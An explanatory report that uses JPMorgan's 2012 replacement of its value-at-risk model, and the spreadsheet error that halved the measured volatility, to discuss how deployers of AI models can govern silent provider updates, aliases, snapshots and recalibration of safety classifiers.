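# Controlling silent model updates in deployed AI systems: lessons from JPMorgan's 2012 risk-model replacement

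## What a silent model update is, and why a bank's risk model bears on it

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase replaced the model it used to measure the risk of one trading portfolio. The measured risk fell by about half overnight, although the portfolio had not changed. The traders tripled the portfolio during that quarter, and the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on it.

Organisations that build AI into their work now routinely face model replacements. Between 3 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released five general-purpose models to business customers, according to its *Changelog*. Each release, and each smaller change between releases, raises the questions that JPMorgan answered badly: who should approve the new version, after what tests, and how to tell whether a lower risk figure afterwards reflects a real fall in risk or only a change in how it is measured.

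In this report, a provider is an organisation that builds or serves an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or process and answers for the result, such as an insurer that sorts claims with a model rented from OpenAI. A silent update materially changes how a deployed system behaves without notice to the people who rely on it.

In *Silent Updates*, a survey of what providers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update by whether the change was publicly disclosed. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts as silent even if the model behind the filter stays the same, while a new version with public release notes does not. They score providers by a stricter test, which requires the disclosure to link the change to a named version and a date, so a blog post about "various improvements" would fail.

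The difficult word in both definitions is "materially". Abraham and Bucknall note that AI rules use words like "material" and "substantial" but rarely set a threshold for them. One reason is that whether a change is material depends on how the model is used. If a model starts writing dates in a different format, a person reading its answers may not notice, but a program that extracts the dates may stop working. Usually only the deployer can judge whether a change is material, and it can do so only if it is told about the change.

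Public disclosure is also a rough test, because a change can be public and still reach few of the people it affects. When OpenAI posts a change in its developer changelog, the engineers who read the changelog know. The managers who signed off the product may not, and its users almost certainly do not. So it helps to ask of any update to whom it was silent:

- Users may go on trusting a tool for a task it now does worse.
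- Deployers may go on relying on tests of a version they no longer run.
- Managers may read a change in a monthly figure as a change in the business.
- Regulators may hold a file that describes an earlier system.
- Investors may compare two quarters that the company measured differently.

The staff who built JPMorgan's new risk model and those who approved it knew about the replacement, but investors learned of it only in May 2012, when the losses were already large.

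### Where a deployed system can change

The core of an AI system is its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The system layer is everything else that shapes behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's words), safety filters, the router that picks a model for each request, and the serving software. People use the system through a surface, such as a chat app or an API (the interface through which other software sends requests). Abraham and Bucknall divide the system in much the same way, and observe that current governance rules mainly concern the model, while many changes happen in the other layers.

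A model with new weights is effectively a new model, even if it keeps its old name. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API but kept the name. Such an update normally means new weights. It was not silent, because OpenAI announced it, but a customer who missed the announcement would have seen the same name as the day before.

A bug fix from September 2026 is an example of a change at the system layer. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on the 22nd. On the 25th it reported that it had fixed a bug in image encoding, the step that converts a picture into a form the model can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images. The models' names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. That was sound advice, because even an improvement can make earlier test results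 out of date. A deployer that finished its image tests on the 24th had results only for the system as it was before the fix.

The same model can behave differently depending on the surface through which it is accessed. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a content filter switched on by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. A company that moves its product from one to the other may find that different requests get blocked, and so may a team that tries a model in a chat app and then builds on the API.

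Numerical precision is a borderline case. A company that serves a model can store its weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a change to the model, but for a deployer it fits better in the system layer, because the company running the servers can do it without a new release from the developer. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One hosting company, Together AI, states the precision at which it serves the model, and another, Groq, does not. Two customers using the same published weights may therefore be unable to tell whether they are running them at the same precision.

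### Holding the weights, calling a snapshot, calling an alias

How much of this a deployer controls depends on how it gets the model.

A deployer that holds the weights on its own machines has the most control. It can keep the file for as long as it likes, choose the precision, write the system prompt and decide when to upgrade the serving software. It can also check that the file is the one it tested by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. But it has to do the maintenance itself, and it can only use models it trained or whose weights a developer has released. Silent updates can still happen, because one of its teams can change a model without telling the others. JPMorgan was in roughly this position, since it built and ran its own risk model.

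Most deployers send requests to a provider's API instead, and each request names a model. The name may belong to a snapshot, a fixed version. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Model IDs and versioning* that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and releases any newer version under a new ID. It says the infrastructure around the model can still change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities), and that such changes occasionally produce "minor differences" in behaviour. Whether a difference is minor again depends on the use. A slightly stricter safety classifier could matter a good deal to a poison helpline, though it will hardly matter to a travel site.

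A snapshot also has an end date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice of 2 June 2026 that several older image models would leave the API on 1 December, which gave developers six months to move. The date can also depend on the seller. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A snapshot lets the deployer choose when to change within a known period and gives it time to test the replacement first.

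A deployer gives up that choice by using an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. Google moves the "latest" alias of each of its Gemini models at every new release, which may be an experimental one, and promises two weeks' notice by email. It recommends a specific stable model for most finished products, but says only that stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI introduced an alias called chat-latest in May 2026 and moved it in June, August and October. The changelog records each move, so none was silent to a developer who read it. But it doesn't describe how the model's behaviour changed, and each entry recommends a different model for production use.

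A deployer cannot tell from a model's name alone whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but its claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. In its changelog, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" but promises to update the underlying model regularly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name deepseek-chat in service since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A deployer has to look up each name it uses, and do so again when the provider changes its naming scheme.

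### Working models and measuring models

The model that JPMorgan replaced calculated value at risk (VaR) and did not make trades. VaR is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of trading days, here about one in twenty. For example, a portfolio with a daily VaR of $100 million should lose more than $100 million about that often. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses could be.

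Banks set limits on such numbers. A limit is a ceiling that should trigger action, such as an order to sell, when the measure crosses it. Because the limit is written in the units of the measure, replacing the model that produces the measure changes what the limit permits. Suppose the limit is $100 million and the old model puts a portfolio's risk at $90 million, which leaves the traders little room. If a new model puts the same portfolio's risk at $45 million, and measured risk grows in proportion to size, the traders can more than double their holdings before they reach the limit, even though nobody has changed it.

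A measuring model is one whose output people use to judge or limit something else. A working model does the job itself, such as answering a customer or sorting a claim. AI systems contain both kinds. Safety classifiers and the automated graders that score another model's answers are measuring models.

OpenAI offers a measuring model of this sort for harmful content. It gives a text or image a score between 0 and 1 in categories such as violence and harassment, and the deployer decides what to do at which score. In the example in OpenAI's moderation guide, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A deployer might set its limit at 0.8 and send anything higher to a human reviewer. OpenAI warns that it plans to continuously upgrade the model behind the name omni-moderation-latest, so policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". If an upgrade lowered the scores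 of images like that frame to 0.75, they would pass without review. The weekly count of flagged images would fall, and a manager could easily conclude that users were uploading fewer violent images.

A metric-lowering swap replaces a measuring model, or its settings, with a version that reports less risk or fewer faults for the same underlying system. The swap need not be deliberate, and the new scores may be more accurate. It becomes a problem when people keep applying the old limit as if the number still meant the same thing. The sample code in OpenAI's guide shows how easily this can arise. It requests an answer from a working model with a version number in its name, gpt-6.2-astra, and has the "latest" alias score that answer. A deployer that copied the code could watch its working model carefully and overlook changes in the model that scores it.

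The comparison with the bank is limited because JPMorgan replaced a model that measured risk, while most AI updates replace a model that performs a task. When only the measuring model changes, the thing it measures stays the same, so any overnight jump in the number comes from the new model. Harm comes later, when people act on the number. Replacing a model that performs a task changes the system's behaviour, which can harm users within hours while every metric stays flat, because no one measured the behaviour that went wrong. The bank's case therefore applies most directly to classifiers, graders and risk scores. It applies less directly to chatbots and coding assistants, where it is useful mainly for showing how an organisation approves a change and who hears about it.

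Three controls from banking apply to both kinds of model, though how fully a deployer can use them depends on its position. One is validation, a check by people independent of the developers that a model is sound and works as intended. Any deployer can have a snapshot validated before adopting it. With an alias, the deployer may have to complete the check within a two-week notice period or do it after the change.

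In a parallel run, an organisation runs the old and new models on the same inputs for a time and explains any differences in their outputs. Explaining the differences matters as much as running the models, because two models can disagree for good or bad reasons. A parallel run needs both versions to be available at once, which an alias alone does not provide.

Rollback, a return to the previous version, also requires that the deployer still have access to that version. If the change was in a provider's filters or serving software, only the provider can roll it back. Rolling back a measuring model restores the old number, but it doesn't undo the trades people made or the images they let through while the new version was in use.

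## How JPMorgan approved a new risk model in January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invests deposits the bank has not lent out. From about 2006, its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The bank called these holdings the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. They were originally meant to make money in a credit crisis, when the bank would be losing money on loans.

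*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the record of a March 2013 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It contains a long report by the subcommittee's staff, the report of the bank's management task force, and internal bank emails. The two reports describe most of the events the same way but give different explanations of why people acted as they did.

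Ina Drew ran the CIO. In London, Javier Martin-Artajo supervised the traders, and the best known of them was Bruno Iksil, whom other traders nicknamed the London Whale because his positions were large enough to move prices. Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, developed the new risk model. Jamie Dimon was JPMorgan's chief executive.

### Why the CIO wanted new models

The first reason was capital requirements. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, and the amount depends on its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier holdings count for more. For derivatives, the bank's own models help set the weights. A unit that has to reduce its total can therefore sell positions or change the models that measure their risk.

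In late 2011 JPMorgan wanted the CIO to bring its total down before stricter capital rules arrived. An internal email of 22 December listed the sources of a planned $13 billion reduction, including $7 billion from changes to models. The new VaR model accounted for only $0.5 billion of that $7 billion, and changes to two other models used in calculating capital made up the rest. The wish for lower capital requirements therefore explains why the CIO wanted to change its models, but it does less to explain why the VaR model became so urgent a few weeks later.

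The CIO and the bank's quantitative research group already disagreed about how much capital the portfolio needed. The CIO put its risk-weighted assets at $20.9 billion on 16 January 2012, about half the research group's average of $40.3 billion for December, though the dates differ. The CIO was not responsible for the official calculation.

Selling positions would have solved the problem without a new model, but it was expensive. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and positions that large are hard to sell without driving down their price. In one January email in the hearing record, the writer could see no option except letting the portfolio "simply die". Another email included a warning that "notionals become scary", meaning the face values, and a request for instructions.

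By March some people in the bank wrote openly about the role of models. "We need to win on the methodology", one of them wrote, adding that the unit could not defend its positions if it had to shrink the book. Another email, about how to divide the portfolio to minimise its capital charge, called the regulatory calculation "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula". Its writer did not think that seeking the best result from the formula was gaming the rules.

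That point is fair, since regulators let banks use their own models partly because a better model can show that a holding needs less capital than a crude one implies. But a unit that benefits from a lower figure is poorly placed to judge whether the model producing it is better. Hagan worked alongside the traders whose risk he was measuring, and he had never built a VaR model before. These facts don't make his model wrong, but they made an independent check by the bank's Model Review Group more important.

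### The breach of two limits

On 16 January 2012 the CIO's VaR rose above the unit's limit of $95 million. The increase also pushed the entire bank's VaR over its limit of $125 million.

An internal explanation attributed the rise to the credit portfolio. Since late December, the traders had been adding contracts on an index of riskier companies to balance other positions. Whatever the old model's faults, the rise reflected a real change in what the traders held.

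According to a March 2012 slide presentation, the bank's rules required a unit over its limit to take immediate steps to reduce its exposure, unless everyone who had granted or accepted the limit gave a one-off approval. JPMorgan used this exception. Staff asked to raise the bank-wide limit temporarily to $140 million, until the end of January, and Dimon replied, "I approve."

The request that reached him also included a forecast that the new model would reduce the CIO's VaR for the positions of 18 January by 44%, to $57 million. The old model must therefore have put it at about $102 million, which was over the unit's limit, while the new figure would be far below it. Anyone reading the request could see that the bank expected the new model to end the breach. The higher limit would cover the days until that model was ready.

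That gave the CIO a strong reason to want an early decision. In an email about the figures for 9 January, a week before the breach, someone had already mentioned "Pat's model" and hoped "we get this approved as we speak". After the breach, the tone became more insistent. In a January email with the subject "CIO VaR", the sender mentioned a "dual plan" and urged the recipient to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR" (the quantitative research group).

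Shortly before the approval, another employee described how the new method would change the figures for Thursday 26 January. It gave a VaR of $69.5 million for the credit portfolio. The employee estimated that this would lower the VaR for the whole CIO to about $76 million, from a reported figure above $115 million. Final approval was expected on Monday, and the employee wrote that "limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday."

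JPMorgan responded to the breach by approving a new risk model instead of cutting the positions, which the traders kept while they waited for approval. The approval request included no proposal to hold the portfolio at its existing size until the reviewers had finished. Doing so would have had little downside if the model was as good as its supporters believed.

### The approval and its open conditions

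The Model Review Group approved the model on Monday 30 January, and the bank applied it to the figures for the previous Friday.

The reviewers had noticed serious weaknesses. In a draft of their review, they noted that staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which they called "error prone, and not easily scalable". They also doubted the market prices used in the calculation. On some days, prices from outside dealers differed widely from those of JPMorgan's investment bank, and the reviewers wanted the CIO to check the data for those days and look for other sources.

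These concerns became action plans listing what the CIO should do about each problem. The same email thread contained the instruction to "go ahead with the implementation". The action plans had no dates, and the CIO never completed them. One plan was to automate the calculation, but the bank's task force later found that neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk staff had checked whether this happened. So staff kept entering data manually into a model that, as the bank later discovered, also contained a formula error.

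It can be reasonable to approve a model with conditions so that a small defect, such as one in a report's layout, doesn't delay it for months. But these conditions concerned the data and arithmetic behind a number that would soon govern how much risk the traders could take. An approval that expired unless the CIO automated the calculation by, say, the end of March would at least have forced another review. Without a deadline, the CIO had little reason to spend money on meeting the conditions once it had its approval on 30 January.

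The bank also did not run the two models in parallel. Staff had results from both models for individual days, as the forecasts for 18 and 26 January show. But they used these results to estimate how far VaR would fall and when the breach would end, not to explain why the models' results differed.

The CIO's chief risk officer had been appointed only at the start of 2012, which made matters worse. The task force observed that the officer was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions that later caused the losses.

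The approval immediately halved the CIO's VaR, from $132 million on 26 January under the old model to $66 million on the 27th under the new one. The bank-wide figure fell by $53 million to $108 million, back under its permanent limit. This implies a revised figure of $161 million for the day before, which exceeded even the temporary limit that Dimon had approved.

Nobody in the chain had reason to be surprised, since the emails had contained forecasts of a fall of roughly this size for more than a week. Those forecasts were probably part of the trouble. Without them, a drop of half would likely have looked like an error and led someone to investigate, but people could take the match with the forecast as confirmation, even though the forecast came from the same model.

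### The limit that stayed at $95 million

The CIO's limit stayed at $95 million when the new model came in, despite a recommendation inside the bank to lower it to $70 million.

The fall from $132 million to $66 million suggests that $1 of VaR on the new model corresponded to about $2 on the old one. This ratio comes from a single day-to-day change and would not hold for every mix of positions, but it is good enough to compare the bank's options.

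| Limit under the new model | Rough equivalent under the old model | Position of the CIO on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| $95 million (kept) | $190 million | Could grow by about 44% before reaching the limit |
| $70 million (recommended) | $140 million | Could grow by about 6% |
| $47.5 million (old limit converted) | $95 million | Still about 39% over the limit |

Even the recommended limit would have been looser than the one the CIO had just broken, but it would have left the traders almost no room to add risk without asking for permission. To be as strict as the old limit, the new one would have had to be about $47.5 million, and the CIO would still have been in breach on the day the model took effect.

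If the old model exaggerated the risk, some increase above $47.5 million would have been justified. Setting a higher limit would have required someone to decide how much risk the CIO should be allowed to take and to defend that decision. Instead, the bank kept the same dollar limit, which doubled the risk the CIO could take without anyone having to justify the increase.

Inertia may explain this better than design. In April JPMorgan told its regulator that it was working on new limits for the credit portfolio, but by then the traders had been using the extra room for more than two months.

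### From $51 billion to $157 billion

By 30 March the portfolio's net face value was $157 billion, three times its size at the end of December. Staff in the bank's quantitative research group calculated that the traders had added $33 billion of credit exposure between January and February. Another participant in the discussion disputed the figure.

The Senate staff concluded that the new model had allowed the CIO both to end its breach and to trade in much greater size. But the traders had their own reasons to keep buying, including losses on existing positions that they hoped to offset, and the model did not make them buy anything. The CIO also went on trading while in breach of limits on a different measure of risk, so it might have done the same with a VaR limit that still worked. However, the January breach had reached the chief executive within days, because it put the whole bank over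 its limit, and the new model removed the only warning that had reached him.

The growth also defeated the CIO's purpose in wanting new models. An email in March referred to "the new RWA increase", meaning risk-weighted assets, and reported that Drew wanted a plan to reduce them. She wanted no more trades until everyone had discussed it. The traders stopped, but by then the positions were far too large to sell quickly.

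Losses were building in the meantime, and the bank's records understated them. On 20 March the CIO reported a loss of about $275 million for the year to date, but the traders wrote that the true loss was $600 million to $800 million larger. One version of the daily report for 10 April showed a loss of $5.7 million, and another showed $394.7 million. So a manager who distrusted the VaR figure could not have relied on the reported profit and loss either.

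*The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg reported on the trades on 6 April. In early May the bank told its regulator that losses had reached about $1.6 billion, roughly a quarter of the eventual total.

JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May and went back to the old one. The rollback was simple because the bank owned both models and still had the data to run them, but the enlarged portfolio remained. The rollback also didn't settle how to measure the risk. In April 2013 the bank adopted another formula for the remaining positions, citing consistency with similar products elsewhere in the bank. This was at least the fourth formula since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

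### What managers, the regulator and investors knew

Senior managers knew a new model was coming and roughly how much it would reduce VaR. The forecast of a 44% fall appeared in at least six internal emails in January, including daily updates on bank-wide VaR and the request that Dimon approved. When the model took effect, the update for 27 January attributed the drop to it.

These emails focused on the size of the fall and the end of the breach. The reviewers' doubts about data and spreadsheets were in a separate exchange. A manager who read only the daily updates would have learned that the figure was about to halve, but would have had to ask why to learn how shaky the calculation was. The emails published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations contain plenty of discussion of the fall, but very little sign that anyone senior thought it needed explaining.

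JPMorgan also copied its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), on emails that reported the limit breaches and forecast the new model's effect. The OCC asked no questions about them at the time. One of its staff went back through the January messages only in May, after the losses were widely known inside the agency, and told colleagues to "note the reduction of CIO VaR by 44% to $57mm".

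The OCC had some excuses. The notice came as a comment in routine emails and described a change that would bring the bank back within its limits. After a quarterly meeting with the CIO in January, OCC staff had also recorded that the part of the CIO's holdings carried at market prices was "decreasing in size in 2012". An examiner who believed this had less reason to worry about a lower VaR, since a shrinking portfolio should have a lower VaR.

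Information also became harder to get as the year went on. In April an OCC employee asked a colleague whether the CIO's regular slide deck was still arriving. The bank apologised for not sending February's valuation report and supplied it with March's. The OCC should have called when reports went missing from a unit that had just broken two limits. Instead, an OCC email in mid-April described the whale trades matter as closed. The agency had received the most important fact about the model, but no routine required anyone to act on it.

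Investors had much less information. When JPMorgan published its first-quarter results on 13 April, it reported the CIO's average VaR as $67 million and did not mention that it had changed the model. On 10 May, in its full quarterly report and a hastily arranged call, it disclosed the change, said it had returned to the old model and raised the first-quarter average to $129 million. In the intervening four weeks, investors who compared the CIO's first-quarter risk with that of earlier quarters were unknowingly comparing results from two different models.

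The replacement was thus a silent update only for investors. Managers and the regulator had been told, but their case is in some ways more troubling because the disclosure achieved so little. They received a number and a date, but they also needed an explanation of why the number was going to fall, and someone whose job was to ask for it.

### The bank's defence and the argument over motive

JPMorgan answered most of these criticisms. It said that the project was more than a year old when the reviewers approved the model, so the CIO could not have invented it to escape the January breach. It also said that people in the bank had thought the old model overstated risk. If they were right, a successful correction would have caused a large fall in VaR.

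JPMorgan argued that it had no duty to tell investors about the new model any earlier. Douglas Braunstein, its chief financial officer at the time, made the case in a letter of 3 December 2012 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, Braunstein described the new model as an "interim change" that the bank had reversed before it filed its quarterly report in May. The bank argued that there had been "no model change within the meaning of" the disclosure rules because that report used the old model, as the previous one had.

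The argument seems sound if one looks only at the formal quarterly reports, but it does not help anyone who relied on the April results, which used the new model's figure. Applied generally, it would also allow a company to replace a measure, publish results based on the new one and owe no explanation, as long as it changed back before the next formal filing.

The disagreement about motive is harder to settle. The Senate staff saw the new model as a way around the limit, because the CIO was in breach, had financial reasons to avoid selling, and pressed the reviewers to approve a model it knew would end the breach. The task force saw the model as a legitimate project that was badly carried out. It accepted that the breaches had led CIO staff to press for a decision, and that the reviewers may have hurried and overlooked operational flaws as a result. But it did not accuse anyone of building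 the model to conceal risk.

The age of the project supports the bank's account of why the work began, but it doesn't explain why the work ended when it did. The emails about keeping up the pressure and about limit issues ceasing on Monday date from the last days before approval, and they are hard to read as anything but a wish to end the breach. The CIO may have started the work because it sincerely believed the old model was too conservative, then rushed the new one through because it was convenient. People who expect a measure to fall, and who gain if it does, are unlikely to look hard for mistakes that lower it.

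The two reports also differ in independence. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the filing with which the bank released its task force's findings on 16 January 2013, acknowledged that regulators might see the facts differently and draw other conclusions. A committee of the board, with its own lawyers and an expert adviser, reviewed the task force's work and agreed with its substance. But Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the SEC, argued in Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) that hiring outside law firms did not remove the bias as long as the bank's employees directed the review. He thought the important question was how the bank had come to dismantle the risk models meant to protect it. The Senate staff had no stake in clearing the bank, although congressional investigators have their own incentive to find a clear culprit. The emails are better evidence of motive than either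 report's summary of them, and they support the Senate staff more firmly on the haste than on the intent to conceal.

The board committee's recommendations were more relevant to Pitt's question than his criticism might suggest. The committee asked for more systematic reporting to the board's risk committee on how the bank approves and governs its models, sets its most important limits, and responds when a unit breaks them. It also asked for internal auditors with expertise in risk, who would examine the risk department more regularly. JPMorgan Chase announced in the same filing that the board had halved Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million.

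## The spreadsheet errors in the new risk model

On 30 January 2012, the Model Review Group approved a method for calculating VaR, consisting of data, formulas and assumptions. The CIO calculated its daily figure in a series of Excel workbooks that staff filled in by hand. After the losses, the reviewers re-examined the model and found several errors in how it ran, one of which had probably lowered the figure. Metrick (2019) writes in the Yale case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* that the bank found the model had not been "properly implemented".

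### How staff produced the daily figure

According to the task force's report, quoted by law professor Kwak in *The Importance of Excel* (2013), the model "operated through a series of Excel spreadsheets", and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next. Each paste could shift a row or leave an old value in place. In 2003, a cut-and-paste mistake by a trader at the power company TransAlta misaligned its bids for contracts and cost the company $24 million. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes that case and classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. It lists JPMorgan's among the 35 caused by wrong formulas or logic.

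Hagan, who created the model, also controlled its operation. According to *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), a blog post that reproduces parts of the task force's appendix on the model, the employee who entered the data and ran the model reported to Hagan from February to April, and Hagan reported to a trader. The post raises the question of what that employee would have done on finding a mistake. Reporting it would have meant telling Hagan that his model was wrong and telling the trading side that its risk was higher than everyone thought.

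The reviewers had asked the CIO to automate the calculation, but it never did. In April, an IT employee who had once been a senior quantitative developer began helping with the manual data entry and operation, though they had the skills to automate the work. The task force also found that staff uploaded data without sufficient quality control and made "frequent formula and code changes", according to the trade magazine CFO.

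Those changes were probably more dangerous than the copying, because a bad formula spoils every figure until someone finds it, while a bad paste may spoil only one day's. Kwak points out that Excel workbooks lack an audit trail, so a user can type over a number without leaving a trace. Each change to a formula could therefore act as a small silent update to the model that measured risk. A manager could not tell from Tuesday's VaR figure whether it had been calculated the same way as Monday's.

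Investigators also found that one component of the calculation in use had never gone through the review, so the January approval was no evidence that it worked. The component's output contributed to the figure that the bank compared with the limit.

The price data were also flawed. Part of the portfolio consisted of tranches, which are slices of the default losses on a group of companies. Some tranches traded so rarely that the CIO used the same price for several days in a row. A VaR model estimates risk from how much prices move, so a holding whose recorded price doesn't change looks safe. The usual remedy is to estimate the missing price changes from similar holdings that trade more often. The CIO did some of this, but the task force found the effort disorganised and inconsistent. According to Kwak, the reviewers had spotted the problem before they approved the model and had told the CIO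 to fix it.

On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, but because of a spreadsheet error the VaR figure did not reflect the loss. Staff in JPMorgan's investment bank saw the mistake first, followed by Hagan and the CIO's risk staff, who corrected it promptly. They regarded it as a one-off and looked no further. This was a poor inference, because an error that hides a loss of that size is evidence of a flaw in the process that let it through, and this process had been running for more than two months with known defects. A wider check that week might have found the formula error while the new model was still in use.

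### Dividing by the sum instead of the average

The most serious error affected how the workbooks measured changes in two inputs, the hazard rate and correlation. The hazard rate is roughly the chance of default per year that market prices imply. Correlation is an estimate of how strongly companies tend to default together, and it greatly affects the value of tranches.

To express a change as a proportion, one has to divide it by something. Hagan intended to divide the difference between the new and old rates by their average:

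intended change = (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, instead of by the old rate, has the practical advantage of giving equal rises and falls the same percentage. If a rate rises from 100 to 110 and falls back, dividing by the old rate gives a rise of 10% and a fall of 9.1%, while dividing by the average gives 9.5% in both directions.

The spreadsheet left out the division by two and used the sum:

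spreadsheet's change = (new − old) / (new + old)

For the move from 100 to 110, this gives 10/210, or 4.8%, when the intended answer was 10/105, or 9.5%. The same thing happens with any other pair of rates:

| Old rate | New rate | Intended change | Spreadsheet's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 110 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 110 | 100 | −9.5% | −4.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

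The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the spreadsheet's answer is always half the intended one. This also halves the calculated volatility, a measure of the typical size of the moves.

The error was hard to see because it was consistent. A rise still appeared as a rise, and a turbulent week still looked more turbulent than a calm one. A chart of the daily changes would have had the right shape but the wrong scale. In Excel, the mistake can be as small as typing SUM instead of AVERAGE in a formula.

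### How much of the fall came from the error

The task force thought the error had "likely" halved the volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not tell by how much the VaR had changed as a result. Although the VaR also fell by half when the new model took effect, from $132 million to $66 million, the error may not explain the whole drop.

If a portfolio's gains and losses depended on a single hazard rate and grew in proportion to it, halving the measured moves would halve the VaR. The CIO's portfolio was more complicated, and for several reasons halving the moves could have reduced its VaR by less, or even increased it.

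Suppose a portfolio has two unrelated sources of risk, with separate VaRs of $60 million and $80 million. Unrelated risks partly cancel out, so under standard assumptions the combined VaR is $100 million, the square root of 60² + 80². If an error halves the larger VaR to $40 million, the combined VaR falls by only 28%, to about $72 million.

Hedges make the error's effect on measured risk even harder to predict. Suppose one position loses $100 million and another, bought to balance it, gains $90 million, for a net loss of $10 million. If the error halves the measured gain to $45 million but doesn't change the measured loss, the measured net loss rises to $55 million and the portfolio looks riskier. Something similar could have happened at the CIO, because the portfolio contained offsetting positions and the task force could not establish whether the error affected every instrument. The task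 force also thought that changes in correlation would have offset part of the error's effect.

The task force also could not determine when the error entered the workbooks. If it was there by 27 January, it may account for much of the overnight fall. If someone introduced it in February, during one of the frequent formula changes, the fall must have come from the new design, the data or some other mistake. With a record of changes, the task force could have settled the question in minutes.

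There is no reliable estimate of how much of the fall in VaR came from the error and how much from the new design. The task force had access to the bank's files but did not give one, and neither Kwak nor Thorne and Collins, who rely on its report, add one. At one extreme, if the error was present from the start and halved the VaR exactly, a corrected model would have given about $132 million, and the new design would have made no difference. At the other, if the error came later, the design and data could explain the whole fall.

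Hagan's own expectation is a useful reference point between these extremes. He had expected the new model to give results about 20% lower than the old one, which would have reduced the CIO's VaR from $132 million to about $106 million, still $11 million above its limit. The actual figure was another $40 million lower. Hagan could have underestimated the effect of his own design, but the forecast of a 44% fall, which circulated before the approval, was already more than twice what he had expected. That gap was a good reason to check the calculation line by line before anyone relied on it.

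### Which cheap check would have caught it

The easiest check would have been a test on known inputs. A tester enters an old rate of 100 and a new rate of 110, then looks at the change the workbook calculates. The answer should be near 10%, so the workbook's 4.8% is plainly wrong. The test takes a few minutes and requires an understanding of percentages but not of credit derivatives. The tester must look at this intermediate step because nobody knows in advance what the final VaR of a large portfolio should be.

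Recomputation by a second person takes longer but can catch a wider range of mistakes. The second person should build the calculation from the written method, without copying Hagan's formulas. For one index and a few weeks of prices, this might take a day or two. Every daily change would have differed from Hagan's by a factor of exactly two, which would have made the cause easy to identify.

Reading through the existing formulas is a weaker check. Thorne and Collins cite research that found errors in roughly 1% to 5% of formula cells, which would mean 10 to 50 wrong cells in a workbook with 1,000 formulas. The same research found that inspection is unreliable and that people are overconfident about their own work. Comparing neighbouring cells won't reveal an error if someone has copied the wrong formula into all of them. Thorne and Collins expect this kind of error to matter more as AI tools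 write formulas, since a mistake in one formula may recur everywhere it is reused. They recommend checking results against a figure that someone has computed or recorded independently.

A parallel run of the old and new models would have been less certain to work. The two models' totals already differed by almost half, and people had a ready explanation, since the new model was supposed to give lower figures. To find the error, they would have had to compare the models position by position and account for each difference. *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* gives a small example of this from corporate finance. Its author once valued a company that their employer was considering buying, and their boss insisted on knowing exactly why the results differed from the investment bankers' figures. Even a careful parallel run is limited, because differences between the old and new models can come from design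 as well as mistakes. Two independent versions of the new model should agree, so any difference between them needs an explanation.

None of these checks would have caught an error introduced in February if JPMorgan had run them only in January. The test on known inputs has an advantage because it is easy to repeat. A workbook can contain a permanent test row with the rates 100 and 110 and the correct answer, and display a warning when the calculated value differs.

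A routine test also helps with a problem of incentives. Kwak argues that an error in the other direction would have been found quickly, because a VaR twice as high would have stopped the traders from building large positions, and the bank's mathematicians would have looked for the cause. He concludes that we should expect banks' VaR figures to be too low on the whole, though he admits that nobody knows how often such errors occur or how large they are. That conclusion goes further than one case can support, but his account of the mechanism is convincing. The events of 10 April fit it fairly well, since the first people to notice that error worked outside the CIO. If people investigate only the results they dislike, they will miss the errors that suit them, but a daily test checks results whether or not people like them.

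### Approving a method and approving what runs

JPMorgan needed to approve both the new model's design, as a sensible way to measure the risk, and its running implementation, as a particular set of files, code, data and manual steps that carried out the design correctly. Neither approval implied the other. For example, the design reasonably called for dividing by the average, but the workbook divided by the sum.

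The reviewers partly recognised the difference between the method and its implementation, since they criticised the spreadsheets as well as the theory. But because they did not make the CIO finish the repairs first, their approval of the method allowed the CIO to run an implementation they distrusted.

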